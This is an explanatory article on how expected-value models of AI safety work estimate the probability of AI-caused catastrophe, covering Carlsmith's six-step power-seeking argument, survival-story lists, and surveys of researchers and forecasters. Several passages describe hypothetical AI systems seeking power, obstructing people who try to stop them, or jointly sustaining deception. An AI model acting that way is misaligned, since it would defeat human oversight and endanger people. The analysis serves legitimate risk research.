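# The probability of AI-caused catastrophe in expected-value models of safety work

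## The quantities in an expected-value model of safety work

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy work intended to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Many people who fund or do this work worry about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody can measure directly how much a given project lowers that risk. NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world.

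Funders and researchers who want to estimate the value of safety work usually start from a probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They guess what share of that probability the work would remove, then multiply both by the size of the loss. They can then compare the result with the cost of the work, or with the good that the same money would do elsewhere.

### Expected value and Fermi estimates

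An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $500 has an expected value of 50 cents, although no ticket ever pays 50 cents. The same arithmetic works for deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers a process that has a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people and otherwise kills nobody. Multiplying the two numbers gives 120 expected deaths.

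*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* treats the gamble as at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, and possibly a good deal worse, because people are normally risk averse. Investors, for instance, want a higher expected profit before they accept a higher risk. A plain expected-value model has no term for risk aversion, so anyone who is averse to very large losses has to add one.

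The inputs are mostly guesses, which makes most of these models Fermi estimates. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation that multiplies a few guessed quantities to find an order of magnitude, that is, the right power of ten. NunoSempere gives one for the cost of lowering existential risk through technical safety research. It has four inputs:

- the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points;
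- the community has between 300 and 10,000 members;
- each member costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year;
- the average career so far has lasted 3 to 7 years.

Multiplying the number of people by the annual cost per person and the number of years gives the total spent, and dividing that total by the risk removed gives the cost per unit of risk reduction. With round values from within the ranges, 2,000 people at $100,000 each per year for 5 years cost $1 billion. If they removed 0.2 percentage points of risk, each hundredth of a percentage point cost $50 million. Using the full ranges, NunoSempere calculates a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per hundredth of a percentage point.

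The top of that range is almost 700 times the bottom, mainly because of the guess about risk removed. The two ends of that guess differ by a factor of 200, compared with about 33 for the size of the community and a little over 2 each for pay and career length. Better payroll data would hardly help, because the estimate depends mainly on the effect of the work, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. SoGive's editors added a note doubting all four inputs, and suspected among other things that the community had removed more risk than the range allows.

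### The basic equation

Most of the models share one equation:

value of the work = absolute risk reduction × loss avoided

The absolute risk reduction is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. To find it, a modeller needs the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe given the safety work already expected to happen, and the lower probability that would hold if the extra work went ahead as well. The relative risk reduction is the same fall as a share of the baseline. If a project takes the risk from 10% to 9%, the absolute reduction is 1 percentage point and the relative reduction is 10%. Writing *p* for the baseline risk, *r* for the relative reduction and *L* for the loss, the equation becomes:

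value of the work = *r* × *p* × *L*

With a loss of 8 billion lives, a fall of 1 point is worth 80 million lives in expectation. (Whether *L* should also include future generations is a separate dispute, and it can change the answer by many powers of ten.)

The probability of catastrophe enters this equation only as *p*. It limits how much a project can reduce the risk, since no project can remove more risk than there is, but it does not determine the size of the reduction. Suppose one person puts the baseline at 50% and thinks a project would remove a thousandth of it, while another puts the baseline at 5% and thinks the same project would remove a fiftieth. The first expects a reduction of 0.05 percentage points and the second expects 0.1, so the second has twice as much reason to fund the project despite being far less worried about AI. Two people can also agree on *p* and still disagree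 sharply about the value of the work because one of them thinks *r* is close to zero.

Some recent economic models of the pace of AI development separate the probability of catastrophe from the effect of safety work on it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) starts with a 75% probability that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during a full-speed takeoff (a period of very rapid growth in AI capability). It takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model then expresses the danger as a hazard rate, the monthly risk of catastrophe for a world that has escaped it so far. Summing the monthly rates gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. A separate parameter represents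 how much a month of safety research would lower the danger, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has measured that productivity in units of hazard.

A modeller also has to specify whether a relative reduction applies to the hazard or to the probability of catastrophe. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same 75% as its reference, a fixed amount of new safety knowledge halves every later hazard. If researchers had that knowledge from the first day of the takeoff, the cumulative hazard would fall from 1.386 to 0.693, and the probability of catastrophe would fall by a third, from 75% to 50%. A modeller who halved the probability instead would get 37.5% and overstate the benefit by half. The difference almost disappears at low risks. With a baseline probability of 10%, halving the hazard leaves about 5.1%.

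The product of the equation is also easy to mistake for the price a funder should pay. NunoSempere gives the example of good headphones, which might be worth $6,000 or more to someone through better mood and more work done. That person still should not pay $6,000, because excellent headphones cost less than $500. Similarly, a very large loss makes almost any reduction in risk look worth buying when a funder compares it with, say, global health charities. A funder who has already decided to spend a limited budget on existential risk should ask how cheaply the best available project removes a hundredth of a percentage point of risk.

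### What a quoted probability refers to

People often discuss the baseline informally as "p(doom)", the probability that someone gives to advanced AI ending badly. Copying such a figure into the equation is risky because people who give one are not all estimating the same thing. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of published figures, sorts them under at least four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly.

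The probability and the loss in an expected-value model must refer to the same event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three permanent outcomes. Extinction means that no living human remains. Irreversible collapse means that some people may survive, but the capacity to restore a viable civilisation is permanently lost. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly amid material prosperity. A modeller who multiplies a probability of disempowerment by 8 billion deaths counts deaths that disempowerment need not involve.

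Other definitions are based on the number of deaths. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord mentions one that defines a global catastrophe as a single disaster that kills at least 10% of all people alive. The Black Death may have reached that threshold, but Ord does not think it posed an existential risk, since civilisation did not collapse even in Europe, where about a third of the population died. Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula relating the two kinds of event. The existential risk that runs through a civilisation-scale catastrophe is the probability of that catastrophe times the probability that at least one of the permanent outcomes then follows. If the first were 10% and the second 20%, this route would contribute 2 percentage points. Total existential risk also includes the probability of permanent outcomes that arrive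 without any such catastrophe, for instance through a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems.

Deadlines can change a figure just as much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which produces a probability of about 11% over one year and about 70% over ten. For the 75% figure, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts hazard only during the takeoff and assumes that the danger then ends, for example because a highly capable AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. Someone who expects the danger to continue would need a larger number. The figure is also for development that nobody slows down, so it is the wrong baseline for someone who expects governments or companies to slow it.

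Estimates also differ in whether they assume that advanced AI gets built. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds it before the deadline, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone does, the overall probability of catastrophe from advanced AI is 10%. The forecaster could reasonably give either 20% or 10% when asked how likely an AI catastrophe is. A model that multiplies the 10% by the 50% again will mistakenly halve the estimated risk.

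Of the conditions attached to a probability of catastrophe, the one about safety work causes the largest errors in a model of that work. Some estimates already allow for the efforts that people will probably make, while others assume that nobody does anything more. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview with an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gives an estimate of the second kind. Shah's "extremely rough" guess was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, even without additional intervention from current longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future). That leaves about a 10% chance of this kind of extinction.

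Suppose a funder takes the 10% as the baseline for a new research programme and expects the programme to remove 5% of whatever risk remains. The model then gives a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. But other people will work on safety even without this funder. If their work would bring the risk down to 6% (a number made up for this example), the programme removes 5% of 6%, or 0.3 points. With 8 billion lives at stake, the funder has estimated 40 million expected lives saved when the correct figure is 24 million. The error is larger if the funder subtracts the final risk of 5.7% from the original 10%. That gives 4.3 points, about fourteen times too high, because the funder has credited the new programme with everyone else's work.

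A modeller who collects several published figures will find all of these differences among them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that modellers cannot directly combine estimates that rest on different conditions, time horizons or definitions of the outcome. An average of Shah's 10% and the AI Futures Project's 75% would not be the probability of any specific event.

### Three branches

A funder of alignment research needs to know how much of the risk lies in futures where research could make a difference. Even a baseline with a clear event, deadline and set of conditions leaves this out. A model can include it by dividing the future into branches, which are mutually exclusive cases that together cover every possibility.

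Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats the difficulty of building safe advanced AI as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and divides it into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, and preventing it requires substantial but achievable scientific and engineering work. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are.

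Researchers can only give these cases credences, which are the probabilities a person assigns to claims. Anthropic cautions that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so good behaviour in today's models is limited evidence about which scenario is true. People at the company still tend to take the harder cases seriously. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, uses a scale of difficulty that compares alignment to building a steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, and solving P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level remains very possible and is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level, though he accepts that the truth could be close to it.

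The branches used from here on follow Anthropic's division with slightly sharper edges. In the easy branch, the methods that developers would use anyway are enough to align highly capable AI. In the effort-dependent branch, the amount of safety work affects whether alignment succeeds. In the infeasible branch, no achievable amount of work would make highly capable AI reliably safe. The total risk is the sum, over the branches, of each branch's probability times the risk within it:

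total risk = P(easy) × risk if easy + P(effort-dependent) × risk if effort-dependent + P(infeasible) × risk if infeasible

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The event is an existential catastrophe that AI causes this century. The figures do not assume that anyone builds highly capable AI, and they account for the safety work people are expected to do, so the total is a baseline risk in the sense of the basic equation.

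The easy branch has a probability of 50% and a risk of 2%. The risk is above zero because developers can fail at an easy task, a possibility that Hubinger also raises for the steam-engine case. The effort-dependent branch has a probability of 35% and a risk of 30% after the expected work. The infeasible branch has a probability of 15% and a risk of 80%. This risk is below 100% because developers might never build such systems, or might build unsafe ones that don't cause an existential catastrophe.

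| Branch | Probability of the branch | Risk within the branch | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 2% | 1.0 points |
| Effort-dependent | 35% | 30% | 10.5 points |
| Infeasible | 15% | 80% | 12.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 23.5% |

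## Estimates built by breaking the risk into steps

One common way to estimate a baseline risk, such as the 23.5% in the three-branch example, is to break the path to catastrophe into a series of events. The forecaster estimates the probability of each event, assuming all the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the estimates.

Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the method to AI in six steps and estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which then invited a dozen reviewers to comment and asked most of them for their own numbers. A group of superforecasters, people with a strong measured record on short-range forecasting questions, later went through the same steps. Readers can use their answers to trace disagreements about the total to particular steps.

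### Carlsmith's six steps

The report covers catastrophes in which AI systems gain unintended power over humans. It leaves out harm from people who misuse AI that obeys them. The argument starts with the observation that money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal. An AI system that plans well and has a faulty goal may therefore have a reason to acquire them and to obstruct anyone who tries to stop it.

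Carlsmith calls the systems that could do this APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to work out what they would gain from more power. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier steps.

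1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. Carlsmith takes this from forecasts of AI progress and does not argue for it in the report.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%. Many valuable tasks seem to need planning and strategic awareness. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do those tasks instead.
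3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%. Developers select systems for behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. On the other hand, training strongly against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and ordinary testing should expose many problems.
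4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to come first and give people a chance to react, but doubts that every developer will be careful.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%. A trillion dollars is roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, a long way short of losing control of the world.
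6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The running product falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that skip one of the steps, such as a developer deploying a dangerous system that does not look attractive. Low and high guesses for each step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps.

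These figures already allow for the safety work and emergency responses that Carlsmith expects, so the total is a baseline risk. Because the total is the product of the steps' probabilities, a project that lowers any one of them by a tenth and leaves the others unchanged also lowers the total by a tenth, which makes safety work easier to value.

The third step is true if alignment is hard but achievable, and also if no amount of work could achieve it. The 40% covers both cases without showing how much of the risk comes from each, which a funder of alignment research needs to know.

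### What other people put into the same steps

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected the superforecasters' answers. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform and made final updates in May 2023. The table shows their median answers beside those of Carlsmith and three invited reviewers: the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the philosopher David Thorstad.

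| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 30% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
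| Product of the steps | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters put the chance that APS systems become feasible, attractive to build and hard to align at 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure. But they gave only a 0.5% chance that the last three steps would follow, about fifty times less than Carlsmith's 25%. The disempowerment step contributes a factor of 8 to that difference, and the steps before and after it contribute about 2.5 each.

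Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about whether people can contain dangerous AI systems once those systems start doing damage. The last step instead concerns how bad a world run by AI systems would be, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question for ethics. Using his 95% for this step in the superforecasters' chain raises their product only to 0.5%, so the containment steps would still leave a tenfold gap.

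Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to their raw numbers on questions that reach decades ahead. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate. The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. On a separate question, they gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together those imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. The later deadline and the different definition may explain why this is higher than 1%, but it is twelve times the product of their six steps.

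The invited reviewers' total estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77% from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research organisation. Thorstad's total is lower than Carlsmith's almost entirely because he rated alignment difficulty 400 times less likely and disempowerment 80 times less likely than Carlsmith did. Garfinkel's total is low mostly because he expected longer timelines and easier alignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who estimated 0.5%, also expected longer timelines. He thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI capabilities jumped suddenly or many systems kept up a deception together for a long time.

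Timelines affect the total less than public debate about them might suggest. If APS systems are certain to be feasible by 2070 and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, his estimate rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. The reviewer Eli Lifland kept Carlsmith's figure for this first step but reached a total about six times as high, mainly by doubling the chance of disempowerment and nearly doubling the chance that alignment is hard. The 7.9% doesn't account for the possibility that an earlier arrival could make the later steps more likely by leaving less time for alignment research.

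### Does a chain of steps bias the answer?

Soares and Lifland both objected to the argument's form as well as its numbers. People dislike giving very high probabilities because it feels overconfident, and multiplying several slightly low estimates can make the total much too low. If the right figure for each of six steps were 95%, the total would be 74%, but a forecaster who cautiously gave each step 80% would get 26%.

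Forecasters can also forget what they assumed in earlier steps. Carlsmith's fifth step assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite the safeguards in place. A forecaster who judges the world's competence as though this had not happened will give that step too low a probability. This group of errors is called the multiple-stage fallacy.

Lifland was concerned about the number of developers. A forecaster working through the steps tends to ask whether a single AI system would get out of control, but Lifland thought the harder problem was reaching a stable position in which nobody, in any company or country, releases such a system. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that permanently disempowers humanity, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 40%.

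Both reviewers would rather start from what safety requires. It might require five things, for example: researchers find a workable alignment method, the method keeps working as systems improve, every leading developer adopts it, nobody steals an unsafe system and deploys it, and all this lasts. If each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of safety is 33% and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. With this approach, reluctance to give high probabilities raises the estimate of risk.

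Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He warns in the report that people may underrate the links between steps, that extra steps tend to lower the total, and that a catastrophe can happen even if some steps are false; for that last reason, he calls the total a lower bound. He replies that a short argument can hide how many things must go wrong. A bias in one method does not show that another is better, and some outcomes depend on many conditions. He conceded to Lifland that a position where nobody deploys such a system matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, including misuse of aligned AI and disasters unrelated to AI.

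Arithmetic cannot show whether breaking the risk into steps biases the estimate, because a person with consistent beliefs gets the same answer whether they estimate the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe and reaches a 95% chance of avoiding it. This is weak evidence against bias, since he chose the numbers to agree with the originals and says he was used to thinking in six steps.

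The re-estimates are a better test. The superforecasters' overall figure of 1% is five times the product of their steps, and Kokotajlo's overall 65% is well above his product of 44%. Both differences are in the direction Soares and Lifland would predict. Part of the superforecasters' difference may come from using medians, because the product of six medians need not equal the median total. Most of the other reviewers gave a total that matches their product, but they may have calculated it by multiplying their steps.

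The form of the argument may well lower some people's estimates, by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 5 in these two cases. But it cannot explain the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the one in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, because both use the same three-step version from Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith gives 65% for feasible APS systems, 35% for hard alignment and 20% for a resulting catastrophe, which multiply to just under 5%. Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

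In their written exchange, Soares and Carlsmith explain their numbers. Soares expects alignment to be too hard to finish in the short time between when the first sufficiently capable system is built and when somebody deploys one recklessly, though not harder than anything humanity has ever attempted. Carlsmith expects years of work on weaker systems that are similar enough to teach researchers something about the real problem. Soares thinks developers will train away the visible signs of dangerous plans and carry on. Carlsmith thinks there would be a much bigger reaction if a system were caught planning to kill everyone. He attributes most of the gap between their estimates to being somewhat more hopeful than Soares on many separate questions.

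Safety requires fewer things to go right than the five-part list implies, because some of them are enough on their own. For example, if nobody can build APS systems by 2070, the catastrophe Carlsmith describes mostly cannot happen by then, whatever the state of alignment research. Disaster can also happen in more than one way, since any of several developers might cause it. But the ten-developer example gives 40% only if the rest of the world cannot contain one developer's mistake. That question falls under the steps on which the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed most.

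### Listing the ways to survive

More recent work has turned the method around. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in circulation by January 2025, describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
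- people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Destruction requires all four routes to fail, because any one success prevents it. If each route has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. The three philosophers think the difficulties facing each route make the 90% figures unreasonable, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives scientific barriers and bans together an 80% chance of success must give the other two routes together a chance of more than 75% to keep the total risk below 5%.

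This total measures something different from Carlsmith's. It covers a few thousand years and counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice, but not a world where AI systems hold political control and leave people much freedom in private life. Cappelen and colleagues rely on the long horizon when they answer a critic who thinks alignment is likely. They point out that over thousands of years even nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe.

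The method also shares a weakness with Carlsmith's, because it multiplies the probabilities of four failures that may be connected. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, notes that overseeing a very powerful AI will probably take other AI systems, which must be aligned for the oversight to work. If half of the 50% chance that oversight works depends on aligned AI, that chance drops to 25% once alignment has failed. Accounting for this raises the estimated risk from 6.25% to 9.4%, an increase of half (Grossi calls it a third). Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for the connection, since it uses the chance that oversight fails when alignment has failed, but people may fill in that number without making the adjustment.

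Some steps are connected through human decisions. In Grossi's example, a ban on AI research might also slow safety research, leaving people less able to control a powerful system if somebody built one anyway. The failed attempt to prevent catastrophe one way would make a later attempt less likely to succeed.

Any list of ways to survive may also be incomplete, so Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a fifth entry for whatever they have missed. Grossi shows that this helps little, because the result depends on how many possibilities the entry contains, which nobody knows. Giving the fifth entry a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%, but if it contains four separate possibilities at 50% each, the risk falls to 0.4%. Each extra entry in a list of ways to survive lowers the estimated risk, as does each extra step in a list of steps to disaster.

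Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argues that a list of steps to disaster gives a lower bound on the risk because it misses other routes to disaster. A list of ways to survive gives an upper bound because it misses other ways to survive, which might include many misaligned AI systems holding each other in check. Dung recommends making both estimates and treating a lower bound above the upper bound as proof of a mistake. This test is sound if both estimates use the same definition of the event and the same deadline, but the bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are right. If Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment should be 5%, as the superforecasters think, the true risk could be well below Carlsmith's lower bound.

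### When uncertainty about the steps moves together

So far each step has had a single probability. People who estimate these probabilities are usually unsure of them, and that uncertainty can change the average a great deal.

Suppose an estimate has six steps, each with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and both values are equally likely to be correct. If the steps are independent, so that learning the value for one reveals nothing about the others, each step averages 0.5 and the product averages 0.5^6, or 1.6%. If the steps are instead either all 0.9 or all 0.1, the product is either 53% or one in a million, and it averages 26.6%. This is seventeen times higher, although the uncertainty about each individual step is the same.

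Real steps are likely to be correlated. Someone who learned that governments and companies respond badly to warnings would raise their estimates of both the chance of a trillion dollars of damage and the chance of disempowerment. Nine of Carlsmith's invited reviewers gave a number for all six steps. Averaging their answers to each step and multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%, which is the average risk across every possible combination of their answers. Multiplying each reviewer's own six answers first, and then averaging the nine products, gives 11.2%. The second figure is twice as high because reviewers who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others, though nine people are a small sample and Kokotajlo and Lifland account for almost three quarters of that figure.

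The median of a range like this can be far from its mean. The median of the nine products is 3.5%, less than a third of the mean. The relative gap is larger in the example with six independent steps, where the 64 equally likely combinations of high and low values have a median product of 0.07% and a mean of 1.6%. Nearly nine tenths of that mean comes from the seven combinations in which at most one step is low.

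An expected-value model needs the mean of the baseline risk *p*, because each possible value of *p* counts in proportion to its size and its probability. Suppose a project removes 1% of whatever risk exists, with 8 billion lives at stake. If the six steps are independent, a funder who used the median risk would expect the project to save about 58,000 lives. The correct expectation is 1.25 million, because the project does most of its good in the few cases where the risk is high. If the steps all move together, the expectation is about 21 million.

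This calculation assumes that the project removes the same share of the risk in every case. If the project achieved nothing in the most dangerous cases, using the mean of *p* alone would give too high a value. The funder would have to multiply *p* by the relative reduction *r* in each case and then average the results.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, Bates takes nearly the opposite view of averages, arguing that the mean is misleading when the uncertainty about a chain of steps spans several powers of ten. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, which matches the six-step example only by coincidence. Bates concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

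Both of those claims can be true while the mean is much higher. In the example where six steps move together, there is a 50% chance that the risk is one in a million, but the mean is still 26.6%. A funder who wants to use the 1.6% in an expected-value model should first check that it is an arithmetic mean and that the calculation behind it allowed pessimistic answers to different steps to occur together. Bates's emphasis on the spread is useful for a different decision. He advises funders to spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, since a plan designed for the average may suit neither.

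### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster can handle every step carefully and still have the wrong list of steps, or a mistaken theory of how AI systems behave. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is:

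P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe from an experiment at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader should then put the probability of catastrophe at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. One analysis of biomedical papers, cited by Ord and colleagues, estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them faced the scrutiny given to leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

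According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Carlsmith's calculation is one line of multiplication, so the doubt is about the theory that capable planners tend to seek power and the model that turns this theory into six steps.

Correcting for possible flaws in the reasoning matters most for extreme estimates. Thorstad's estimate is 0.00002%, or about one in five million. Someone who sees even a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe in that case, should put the risk at about 0.05%, more than two thousand times higher. The same correction lowers very high estimates. Given a 10% chance that Soares's reasoning is flawed, and again a 5% risk in that case, his estimate falls from 77% to about 70%.

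Allowing for the chance that Carlsmith's argument is unsound could raise or lower his estimate of about 5%. If that chance is 30% and the risk in that case is 1%, the total falls to 3.9%. If the risk in that case is 10%, the total rises to 6.6%. Carlsmith had already tried to allow roughly for doubts of this kind in his probabilities. He had a general sense that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. A modeller who applies the full correction to the 5% would therefore partly count these doubts twice.

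## Estimates collected from experts, forecasters and language models

A modeller can ask many people for the overall probability of catastrophe and combine their answers, instead of breaking the path to catastrophe into steps. Researchers have asked AI scientists, forecasters with strong track records and, more recently, language models. Typical answers range from under 1% to over 50%. Part of that range comes from differences in the questions and the respondents, but people also disagree widely when they answer the same question.

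### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

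Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the individual answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. One respondent in twenty therefore answered 70% or more, and their answers account for at least 3.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean.

AI Impacts also asked the question in other wordings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, gives a mean of 14.4% for a version limited to the next 100 years. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

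AI Impacts collected answers for the next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%. The mean across three pooled versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, was 18.2%. About half the respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

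The median doubled between the two surveys, while the mean rose by only about 2 points. The doubling is weak evidence of a large change in opinion, because many people answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents in every hundred move up to 10%.

Only about a tenth of the researchers replied to the later survey, and nobody knows how the others would have answered. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The respondents are experts in building AI systems, but the probability of catastrophe also depends on how governments and companies react to dangerous systems. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed mostly about that reaction.

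### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. Participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments and competed for money, which gave them reason to think hard about their forecasts.

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the domain experts' was 3%. The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. The medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, were 2.13% and 12%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause, so both groups regarded AI as a large part of the total risk.

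Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did not converge, however long they talked, though the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the gap does not show how common either view is.

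Forecasters with strong records disagree about AI risk. Samotsvety, a group of successful competitive forecasters, has published much higher estimates than the XPT superforecasters did. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the subject for longer and had more technical expertise. The commenter also said that the two groups had used different rules for deciding whether the event had happened, but thought this difference could not fully explain such a large gap.

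The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe of the size used in the XPT. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of an article by that news agency, gives the medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
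|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The event and final deadline match those in the XPT, so the two sets of answers are fairly directly comparable. Over four years of rapid AI progress, the superforecasters' median rose only slightly, from 2.13% to 2.4%, while the experts' fell from 12% to 5%. Different experts took part in the two studies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that anyone became less worried.

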